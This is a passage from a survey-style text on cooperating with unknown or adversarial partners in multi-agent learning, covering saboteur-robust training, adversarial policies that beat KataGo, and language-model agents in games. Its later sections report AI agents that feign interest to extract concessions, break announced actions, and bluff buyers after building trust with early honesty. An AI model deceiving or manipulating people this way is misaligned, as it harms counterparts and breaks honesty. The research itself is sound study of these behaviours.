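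The two targets can lead to different behaviour even without a blocker. In the earlier stag hunt, hunting hare earns 3 with anyone, while hunting stag earns 4 with a stag hunter and 0 with a hare hunter. An agent that maximises its worst-case payoff always hunts hare. An agent that hunts stag with probability x has a regret of 1 − x with a stag hunter and 3x with a hare hunter, so it minimises its maximum regret by hunting stag a quarter of the time. Maximising worst-case payoff suits tasks where results below some level are unacceptable, such as surgery. If missed cooperation matters too, minimising regret is more suitable, but computing regret requires a best response to every training partner.

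Villin and colleagues compared the targets in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The nine training partners included a constant cooperator, a constant defector and tit-for-tat. The new partners were 512 random variations on the training partners.

| Training method | Training partners: average | Worst payoff | Largest regret | New partners: average | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
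|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Equal mix of partners | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Copies of itself only | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

The agent trained for worst-case payoff mostly defected. It earned 3 with the constant defector, the maximum possible with that partner. Its largest regret was 9, the amount each of two copies loses if both defect throughout and earn 3 instead of cooperating and earning 12. Training had concentrated on the constant defector, so the agent never learned how to respond to cooperation. Villin and colleagues think another policy could have the same worst-case payoff and do better with other partners. However, this agent also had the highest average with the new partners.

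The guarantee extends to new partners only if they resemble the training partners. Villin and colleagues prove that the worst-case payoff falls by less than εT²M/2 if each new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than ε in total. Here T is the number of steps and M is the largest payoff in one step. In the prisoner's dilemma test ε was 0.5, so the bound allows a fall of 11.25, though the agent could lose at most 3. The measured worst-case payoff didn't fall. Because the bound grows with T², it is even looser for longer tasks.

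### Cooking with strangers

In Villin and colleagues' second experiment, two chefs in a video game cook and deliver tomato soup while each sees only part of the kitchen. Each delivery earns both chefs 20 points. The researchers trained agents with ten partners that differed in their attitudes to risk and to other players' rewards, then tested the agents with ten hidden partners produced in the same way and with ready-made partners from Melting Pot, a public benchmark. The scores below are averages over three training runs and two kitchens.

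| Training method | Hidden partners: average | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Melting Pot: average | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Worst-case regret | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Equal mix of partners | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
| Its own earlier versions | 152.2 | 16.7 | 369.7 | 121.5 | 40.7 | 294.8 |
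| Copies of itself only | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |
| Random actions | 32.2 | 0.0 | 445.0 | 60.6 | 0.0 | 307.3 |

Training for worst-case payoff gave the highest average and the highest worst case in both tests. The best earlier Melting Pot agent averaged only 102.3 after 25 times as much training, but it had never practised with these training partners. The agent trained for worst-case payoff was only partly protected with hidden partners, where its worst case was 66.0, compared with 225.3 with its training partners. Training for regret produced the smallest regret with the hidden partners but not with the Melting Pot partners. Villin and colleagues suspect that their estimates of the best available payoffs were too rough.

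Caution alone can't explain these gains. A fully trained best response to the equal mix would, by definition, have the highest average score with the training partners. The agent trained on that mix averaged 209.7 with them, while the cautious agent averaged 266.9, so the first agent had not finished learning. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing probabilities worked like a curriculum. The experiment also tested unfamiliar habits, not sabotage, because the researchers chose preferences that made the partners varied but cooperative.

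### Teammates with another goal

Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly argue in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) that agents in real deployments can't assume their teammates mean well. In one of their examples, a power plant has to coordinate with unfamiliar agents from allied plants, and an attacker might secretly control one of those agents. Ad hoc teamwork is attractive because different organisations can combine their agents without retraining them, but this openness also gives an attacker a way in.

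Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from an unskilled partner. In the cooking game, either might block the way to the pot. Giving an unskilled chef an easier job helps the team, but a saboteur could use any job to do damage. The paper asks researchers to specify which adversaries may join a team, how varied those adversaries are, and how the agent's reward should account for them. It reports no experiments.

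Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, tested teams with one hidden traitor. (A *Byzantine* failure is one in which a member may do anything, because of a fault or an attack.) Each agent uses what it has seen during the game to estimate which teammate is the traitor, and acts on that estimate. The researchers compared this with a single policy that does well on average over all possible traitors. They consider it too conservative to treat every teammate as a potential adversary, because an attacker is unlikely to control all of them.

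In one test, four soldiers in the video game StarCraft II fought three enemies, and one of the four was a traitor trained to do as much harm as possible to the already trained team. Under the single policy, two injured soldiers mistook the traitor's advance for help and retreated, leaving a weaker ally exposed. Soldiers that estimated who the traitor was protected their weak members and concentrated their fire. They did about as well as soldiers who had been told the traitor's identity and, when there was no traitor, about as well as an ordinary team. Averaged over several kinds of attack and malfunction, agents that made such estimates earned 25% more reward than the comparison methods in StarCraft and about 6% more in two simpler games.

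However, the honest soldiers had trained together, so they were not strangers. There was never more than one traitor, and a soldier could not become a traitor during a match.

Protection against one kind of disturbance may also fail against another. For *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments with teams controlling robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Teams that withstood noise in every member's actions could still fail when noise affected what a single member observed. Under mild disturbances, settings that improved cooperation also improved robustness, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew.

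*Learning to Contest* (2026) reports tests on teams of six with up to four defectors. A lone free-rider was the hardest case, because more defectors left less surplus from cooperation to take. With saboteurs, several might be harder than one, since they want the team to fail and don't need a surplus.

### A saboteur in a team of language models

In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four language models discuss a problem for four rounds without assigned roles, then decide by majority vote. In one task, the team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. The error is the number of places each item is from its position in NASA's ranking, added up over all 15 items.

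The researchers gave one model NASA's reasoning and told the others who the expert was. The expert alone had an average error of 14.8, but the team's was 25.4. When all four models had the expert information, the team's error was 16.2, so discussion itself did little harm. In the transcripts, non-experts proposed positions halfway between their own and the expert's. Teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert, as did larger teams.

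In a separate test, nobody had expert information, and one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team do badly. Pappu and colleagues report that performance fell very little in the Moon task and in a similar task about a fire on a yacht. They suggest that the team diluted the saboteur's ranking just as it had diluted the expert's.

Averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If four rankings count equally, a quarter of every deviation carries into the group's ranking, and the worst possible ranking deviates much further than an expert's. The vote probably helped too, because the saboteur had only one vote in four and needed to persuade the others. The test used three runs per condition and two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. A more skilled saboteur might argue for moving one or two vital items instead of defending an absurd list.

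### What suspicion costs

Suppose caution loses c with each honest teammate and gains h with each saboteur. It then helps on average if the share of saboteurs exceeds c/(c + h). In the corridor, tossing a coin to choose a side gains 0.5 against a saboteur who can predict which way the modeller usually steps, but loses 0.5 with an honest teammate whose side the modeller knows. Tossing a coin therefore helps on average only if more than half of all teammates are saboteurs.

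Villin and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma gives a similar figure. Compared with the agent trained on the equal mix, the most cautious agent earned about 1 point more with the constant defector and averaged about 1.06 points less in the other training pairings. It would earn more overall only if at least about half of its partners were constant defectors. The threshold is much lower where sabotage does great harm. If caution loses 1 point with an ordinary teammate and prevents a loss of 99 points with a saboteur, it breaks even when 1% of teammates are saboteurs.

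An agent that always takes precautions works less well with honest teammates. The agents in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments avoided most of this loss by becoming cautious only when a teammate's behaviour looked suspicious. This works only if the suspicious behaviour appears before the damage is done, so it fails against a saboteur that cooperates until one decisive moment.

A majority vote limits what such a saboteur can do alone, but it also limits an expert. Suppose every lone dissenter in the Moon task is either an expert or a saboteur, and a team with neither has an error of 30. Adopting an expert's ranking would reduce that error by about 10.6, while adopting a saboteur's would raise it by 82, to 112, the maximum for 15 items. The team should therefore defer to a lone dissenter only if the chance of that person being a saboteur is below about 11%.

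## Equilibrium play or best response as a default

An agent needs a rule for dealing with partners it knows little about. Its designer can have it play an equilibrium strategy until there is strong evidence for something else, or have it form a model from whatever evidence it has and play the best response to it. Restricted Nash responses fall between these options, but the designer still has to decide how far to trust the model at the start.

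The case for equilibrium play assumes that the game has two players with opposed interests, that the designer can compute its equilibrium, and that the guaranteed payoff matters more than what an accurate model could add. The agent then earns at least the value of the game against any opponent. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, adds that an agent that plays equilibrium strategies in both seats, such as White and Black in chess, won't lose on average over the pair of games. The strategy also works from the first move. McCracken and Bowling point out that a designer can compute it in advance, whereas an agent that models its opponent does poorly while it is still building the model.

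### More than two players

Equilibrium play loses its guarantee in mixed-interest games, as in Hawk-Dove, and in zero-sum games with three or more players. Schmid explains that these are essentially the same problem. Any two-player mixed-interest game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' combined payoff.

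Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1, and if all three match, nobody pays. When all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each expects 0. But if the other two always show heads, a player who keeps tossing a coin is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 a round, while the other two gain 0.5 each. Equilibrium only rules out gains from one player switching alone, and neither of them could have gained that way. A player who modelled the other two and noticed the pattern would show heads too and lose nothing.

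In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can safely follow different equilibria, because all of a player's equilibrium strategies guarantee the same minimum payoff. In other games, strategies from different equilibria can clash, as in Hawk-Dove when both players choose Hawk. Ganzfried points out that a partner may be rational but have computed another equilibrium, or value the outcomes differently than the modeller assumes.

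Equilibrium-style play can still succeed without a guarantee. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker with a strategy it had learned mostly by playing against itself.

### Superhuman Go programs and their adversaries

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so in principle it has a strategy that guarantees its value. But Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible states, so nobody can compute that strategy. The strongest programs learn by *self-play*, which means playing against themselves and adjusting towards the moves that work best. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, searches through possible continuations using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning.

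Idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium, so one might expect a program far stronger than any human to be hard to exploit. To test this, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo by playing games against a fixed copy of it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent. During a game, the adversary could only make legal moves.

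The adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It led KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large group of stones, and KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it lost the group. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million search steps per move, which can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

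If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a program that loses 97% of its games earns −0.94 on average. A program that resigns every game earns −1, so the two are almost equally exploitable. Schmid makes the same point about chess, where a strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. Exploitability measures how much the worst-case opponent can win, but not how hard it is to find that opponent's strategy. KataGo had been public since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this weakness before.

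From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against the May 2023 version. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two other defences. One defence alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

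| Program | Defence | Program's search steps per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Self-play from attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained from the 2022 version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
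| New program | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program in the table lost often to some new adversary, including the programs that had learned to beat earlier adversaries. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

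The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained a fresh adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. It won 81% of games when the defended program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to beat them once they were known.

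In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained why the training generalised so poorly. Positions of this kind rarely arise in self-play, and they have an enormous number of variants. The program learns the variants it sees but not the many others, including some that people find simple, and an adversary needs to find only one it hasn't learned.

These results undermine the assumption that a program which beats everyone it meets must be close to equilibrium. They don't contradict the theorem about equilibrium strategies, because KataGo doesn't play one. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or using methods designed to approximate an equilibrium, such as the one used to master the board game Stratego. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while its attackers do, so that attackers don't face a fixed strategy.

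The same experiments show a risk of best responses. The adversary, built to respond to one particular opponent, beat that opponent almost every time but lost to human amateurs.

### Poker programs that don't model their opponents

Near-equilibrium play has a better record in two-player poker. DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. At each decision, it works out a new strategy for the next few moves and uses neural networks to estimate the value of later positions. Another program, Libratus, also beat top professionals. Neither relied on a model of its individual opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* attributes the success of such programs to the guarantee that equilibrium play provides.

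A poker program can win by playing an equilibrium strategy because many poker mistakes lose money against it. CFR5 made its profit in the earlier tournament from such mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play uniformly at random, which gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes. Designers can therefore expect more from equilibrium play in games where common mistakes lose against it.

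Beating professionals does not show that a program is nearly unexploitable, because a professional sees only a limited number of hands and has no copy of the program to practise against. Milec and colleagues had SlumBot's full strategy and beat SlumBot by a large margin, which shows how much such a copy can help.

The same caution applies to newer self-play programs. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program for a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. KataGo was also far stronger than any human before Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against it.

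### What the guarantee costs in forgone gains

Even an exact equilibrium strategy may be a poor choice if its opponents make mistakes that it doesn't exploit. For example, in McCracken and Bowling's reruns of the first rock-paper-scissors programming contest, the player that chose its moves uniformly at random placed 20th out of 25. Its total score was −36, close enough to 0 for chance to explain the difference.

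That ranking depends heavily on a few very weak programs. The worst, Peterbot, lost 19,674 points, about 61% of the combined losses of the programs with negative totals. Its 23 modelling opponents won an average of about 855 points each from it. If each had won exactly that amount, removing Peterbot would have left six of the programs that finished ahead of the uniform player with negative totals.

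The winner, Iocaine Powder, showed the same pattern. It won 1,846 points from the three weakest programs, almost half its total, but only 198 from its three strongest rivals, an average of 66 per 1,000-round match, or less than 0.07 a round. Best response is therefore a much more attractive default in a field with many weak players than among strong ones.

A designer can also recover some of the forgone gains without giving up safety entirely, as Safe Policy Selection did for all 24 modelling programs. Uniform play was a worse default in this field than even a bad model with capped losses.

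### When a partner is predictable

The case for best response also depends on assumptions. The partner must behave in ways the modeller can learn, and the modeller must keep observing the partner so that it can correct its mistakes. The partner must also not change its behaviour in response to the model, or at least not faster than the modeller can follow.

People often meet these conditions. In a single round of the ultimatum game described earlier, a receiver who cares only about its own payoff accepts any positive offer, so at equilibrium the sender offers almost nothing. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) uses the game to show why self-play alone may prepare an agent badly for people, whose sense of fairness leads them to behave quite differently. It also cites Meta's work on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, for the argument that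 self-play without human data may not find a strategy that works well when an agent has to cooperate with people.

Suppose a receiver refuses any offer below 0.3. A sender who offers 0.1 gets nothing, while one with an accurate model of the receiver offers 0.3 and keeps 0.7. The sender's safety value is 0, because a receiver could refuse everything, and no offer can leave the sender with less than 0. The sender therefore gives up no guarantee by playing a best response to the model.

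### When a rational partner can't be learned

Partners are harder to predict when they are also modelling and optimising. The economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games, rational players who don't know each other's payoffs don't learn to predict each other, whatever learning rules they use.

A version of the coin game shows the difficulty. Each player shows heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ. Each also gets a tiny bonus for showing heads, and only that player knows its size. For simplicity, both players care only about the current round.

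1. Each player forecasts the probability that the other will show heads, then best responds. Unless the forecast has one exact value, which depends on the player's own bonus, one action is strictly better and the player is certain to choose it.
2. Suppose that both forecasts are accurate and the matcher is certain to show heads. The other player expects this and shows tails.
3. The matcher's accurate forecast is then tails, so it should show tails, which contradicts step 2. Starting with the matcher showing tails leads to the same contradiction.
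4. Both forecasts can therefore be accurate only if each player randomises with exactly the probability that makes the other indifferent. That probability depends on the other's private bonus, so neither player knows what it is.

Foster and Young's theorem covers repeated play, where acting on a forecast gives the partner new evidence. That evidence may change what the partner does next and so make the forecast wrong.

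The economist John Nachbar had found a related conflict in 1997. If each player's beliefs let it learn to predict a sufficiently varied set of strategies, then in many repeated games a player's best response to those beliefs falls outside the set that the other player can learn to predict. For example, fictitious play can learn any fixed mixed strategy, but a fictitious player doesn't follow one, so when two of them play, each has a wrong model of the other.

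These theorems show that learning can't be guaranteed to succeed, but partial success can still be useful. Iocaine Powder beat Phasenbott, the second-best program in the contest, by 111 points over 1,000 rounds, although both were modelling their opponents. Even if it fails to predict its partner, a no-regret learner still averages at least its safety value in the long run.

The premise that the partner won't react is weaker, because a partner who can foresee the modeller's next action can prepare the most damaging reply. McCracken and Bowling note that a modeller can reduce but not remove this risk by randomising and reasoning about what the partner expects.

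### Shared interests, repeated meetings and large stakes

When two competent opponents have nothing to gain from cooperating, equilibrium play is the stronger default if the designer can compute it, because a good opponent makes few mistakes to exploit and is likely to punish any the modeller makes. When the players share interests, best response to a model is the stronger default, because the main danger is failing to coordinate and even a rough model is worth using. When interests partly overlap, neither default protects the gains from cooperation, so methods such as LAFF are designed to enforce a fair agreement.

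In a single meeting, the modeller can't correct its model by watching the partner, so it has to rely on what it knows about similar partners, as the chart reader did in rock-paper-scissors. That favours equilibrium play in a zero-sum game, but in the corridor game, knowing that most people step left is still better than tossing a coin. Repeated meetings give the modeller more data but also give a deceiver more time to profit from a false impression. They therefore strengthen the case for best response only if something limits the modeller's losses.

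Large stakes are a weaker reason for caution than they might seem. In the usual rock-paper-scissors example, playing paper gains 0.25 a round if the model is right and loses 1 a round if the opponent always plays scissors. The modeller should therefore play paper if the chance of facing that opponent is below 20%. Multiplying every payoff by 1,000 doesn't change this threshold.

The threshold does change if losses do disproportionate harm. Suppose losing a round hurts five times as much as winning one helps.

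| Strategy | Average value if the model is right | Average value if the opponent always plays scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| Always paper | −0.75 | −5 |

The modeller should now play paper only if the chance of facing the constant scissors player is below about 14%. Uniform play also has a negative value here, because it still loses a third of the rounds. If a single loss would be unacceptable, it may be better not to play.

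### Partners who can study the agent, and many copies

An exact equilibrium strategy is safe even if an opponent knows every detail of it. An approximate equilibrium strategy may be safe only if opponents don't find its weaknesses, and an agent that models its opponents may be safe only if they don't know how it learns. Both are more vulnerable when an opponent can practise offline against a copy.

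Keeping the agent's code secret gives only limited protection. One member of Wang and colleagues' team, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. Other players have since beaten several different Go programs in the same way. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a public program and use it on a private one with the same weakness.

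Whether such an attack is worth developing depends on how many copies of the agent are in use. Training the adversary took 2,223 processor-days (days of work on one graphics processor). If each successful attack earned as much as one processor-day costs, the attacker would need 2,223 successes to break even. That might not be worthwhile against a single agent that plays occasionally, but it could be against thousands of identical agents. Wang and colleagues' first adversary, which beat KataGo only when KataGo searched little or not at all, took about 20 processor-days, so 21 successes would have covered its cost.

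Copies also share weaknesses, so they fail together. Suppose a designer deploys 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of having a serious weakness. If the weaknesses are independent, about ten agents will have one. If all the agents are copies, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none has a serious weakness and a 1% chance that all of them do.

Using different programs reduces this risk, though not always by much. Without further training, the adversary that had beaten KataGo won only 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but human players adapted the same idea to beat both programs.

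Retraining the same program from a different random starting point may add even less variety. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in small poker games against an attacker who could remove some of their legal actions. An attack developed against one agent did slightly more damage to agents trained from other starting points than attacks developed against those agents individually. Ordinary opponents can't remove a player's actions, but the result suggests that separately trained agents can share weaknesses.

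Copies of a modeller share a learning rule, so a partner that discovers how to mislead one can use the same method on the rest. If the copies pool their observations, they can learn a partner's habits faster and recognise a trick the partner has already tried on another copy. But pooling also lets a partner mislead all of them by behaving deceptively towards one.

Copies may also meet one another. In the corridor game, copies that always step left pass each other every time, but in Hawk-Dove, copies that always follow the equilibrium they prefer both play hawk and get 0.

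## Language-model agents among strategic counterparts

Most of the methods so far assume a short list of actions with known payoffs. Language-model agents bargain in ordinary sentences, so a partner can mislead them with promises and claims as well as actions.

### Feigned interest in worthless items

In an early example that predates today's language models, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017) trained neural networks at Facebook to haggle in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each side knew only its own values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole set, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. Some then practised against a fixed copy of the imitator, and some planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each possible message.

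The researchers found many cases in which an agent asked for items that were worthless to it and later gave them up as a concession. In one conversation, the agent valued two hats at 5 each and the four books and one ball at 0. It first asked for the hats and the books, imitating a type that wanted both, and offered the person only the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

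The agents found this tactic by pursuing a higher score. Nobody had programmed it, and the people in the training conversations were generally honest. Lewis and colleagues gave no figure for how often it happened, and the person might have accepted the same deal if the agent had asked for the hats right away.

The agents also suffered from a mistaken partner model. In the table, a negotiation without a deal counts as 0.

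| Agent | Average score against the imitator | Average score against people | Share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Practised against the imitator | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Planned ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Did both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

The agents had learned to repeat the same demand, which worked better on the imitator than on people. People often refused to give in, even though ending without a deal earned them nothing. The agent that did best against the imitator therefore earned slightly less from people than the imitator did.

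### Announcements and actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured how often more recent models did what they had announced. Groups of five agents played each of six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose its real action, which could differ from the announcement. The table shows how often agents departed from their announcements when all five ran on the same model. Each figure covers 1,000 decisions.

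| Game | What each agent chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish, with the bill split equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol bar | Whether to go to a bar that is fun only if at most two go | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the commons | How many fish to take from a lake that can collapse | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
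| Volunteer's dilemma | Whether to volunteer, when everyone needs at least one volunteer | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public goods | How many tokens to put into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest link | How much effort to make, when the lowest effort sets the reward | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

A model's record in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in the next. A modeller that had seen Claude do what it announced all 1,000 times in the weakest-link game would have badly mispredicted what it did in the volunteer's dilemma.

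Agents can break most of their announcements without anyone losing. In the diner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. The GPT agents usually announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2, while the Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99. When there are only two actions, a listener can reverse an announcement that is almost always false. An announcement that the speaker breaks about half the time, like GPT's in the bar game, is much less useful.

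The rate of broken announcements sometimes changed as the agents saw one another's behaviour. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the diner's dilemma but only 6% in the second. Its payoff stayed at about 2 because it kept ordering the expensive dish but now usually announced it. GPT's rate rose from 10% in the first round of the volunteer's dilemma to 33% in the last.

Shi and colleagues counted a broken announcement as premeditated if it had already differed from the agent's private plan. This was true of more than 90% of broken announcements where the rates were highest, but of only 4.5% of GPT's in the volunteer's dilemma. They caution that the model also generates the written plan, which may not reflect the process that produced the action. The procedure may also have made plans and actions agree more often. The first prompt asked each agent separately what it would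 do and what it would say, and the last showed it the plan again. The plans predicted the agents' actions well, which would help an operator who can read them, but they don't prove an intention to deceive.

### When different models share a table

In the diner's dilemma, ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to an agent's enjoyment and only 1.2 to its share of the bill. An agent that always orders it is guaranteed a payoff of at least 2, the game's safety value. Shi and colleagues also put one agent in a group of four that ran on another model. The payoffs below are per-round averages when the lone agent announced first.

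| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A lone Llama agent earned far less than the safety value. When it heard all the other announcements first, its payoff fell to 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, so the Llama agent did not learn to protect itself.

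Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. Their measurements support this only in part. In groups with GPT agents, the Llama agent's orders matched the others' announcements 52% of the time, while the GPT agents' orders matched Llama's announcements 43% of the time. In groups with Claude agents, the figures were 55% for Llama and 80% for Claude. Llama may instead tend to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce, as it did in all-Llama groups.

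The same model doesn't always lose. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53. Anyone combining models from different companies would have to test the exact mixture.

A large difference in payoffs may also have a harmless cause. In the bar game, one Claude agent that announced last earned 8.55 a round, while each of the four Llama agents with it earned 0.04. The paper's discussion describes the gaps in this game as minimal, but in its full results this gap and several others are above 6. The Llama agents lost almost nothing, because they usually stay home and earn 0 in their own groups too. Claude may have worked out that their announcements were false, or it may just have gone to the bar nearly every time, and its payoff would be much the same in either case.

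The agents also rated how much they trusted one another. In groups of GPT and Claude agents playing the diner's dilemma, these ratings rose while everyone kept ordering the expensive dish. An operator who watched only the ratings could think the agents were cooperating when they were just more often doing what they had announced.

### An agent that estimates its partner's patience

In these experiments, the language model itself had to work out what its partners would do. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes an agent that calculates its moves with formulas from game theory and uses a language model mainly to write the messages. It competed against people and other programs in the GLEE competition, in which agents bargain, negotiate prices and persuade buyers.

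In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value with each round of delay. A patient player has a high *discount factor*, the share of a payoff's value that survives one round. If the modeller's factor is m and the partner's is d, then in a game without a deadline the equilibrium share for whoever makes the proposal is

(1 − d) / (1 − md).

The modeller starts with ten candidate values of d between 0.5 and 0.99, all equally likely, with an average of 0.819. Each candidate predicts what share of the sum the partner will demand. After the partner makes an actual demand, the program multiplies each candidate's weight by e<sup>−z²/2</sup>, where z is the prediction error divided by 0.08. A candidate whose prediction is off by 16 percentage points keeps 14% of its weight, and one that is off by 24 points keeps 1%.

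This rule treats a single demand as precise evidence. In one game, a single demand moved the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92, and the agent made a large concession to a partner it now rated as patient. If the agent's own factor were 0.9, the formula would lower its proposed share from 69% to 47%. The partners who caused such jumps were erratic or reversed their earlier concessions, so one demand was weak evidence about any fixed type.

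Arnold's remedy, *shrinkage*, mixes the new weights with those from before the update. The old weights make up three quarters of the mix in the first update, three fifths in the second and half in the third. With shrinkage, the same demand would move the estimate only to about 0.84, and the proposed share in the example to 65%. In a test with a consistent partner whose true factor was not among the ten candidates, the revised method cut the average error after three demands from 0.053 to 0.023.

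Shrinkage protects the agent from being misled by one odd demand, but not by a partner who keeps up a deception. If a partner's last three demands have barely fallen, the program may count the latest one twice so that it recognises a stubborn partner sooner. The same rule also makes it quicker to believe a partner who is only pretending to be stubborn.

The price negotiation has a similar weakness. The agent doesn't use counteroffers to infer what the partner would accept, because partners have reason to exaggerate, but it treats a rejected price as proof that the price was unacceptable. A buyer can refuse a price it is willing to pay, as the high-value buyers in the two-round sale did.

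### Remembering who lied

In the persuasion game, the seller knows whether each product is good, while the buyer knows only how often products are good and what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose a third of the products are good, a good one is worth $20 to the buyer, a bad one is worth nothing, and the price is $10. If the seller recommends every good product and half of the bad ones, a recommended product has a 50% chance of being good, so the buyer is just willing to pay.

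That calculation assumes a buyer who judges each round separately. Real buyers remembered earlier rounds, and could stop buying for the rest of the game after discovering a single bluff. Arnold's agent therefore never bluffs in the first three rounds, then bluffs less often than the formula allows, and stops after three refusals in a row. Its early honesty also earns the trust that later bluffs depend on, so these rules don't make it honest.

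When the agent bluffed by recommending a bad product, buyers bought it 60% to 74% of the time, depending on whether the message appealed mostly to care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity. The agent chose its appeals partly by what had worked before, so these figures don't show that the wording caused the difference.

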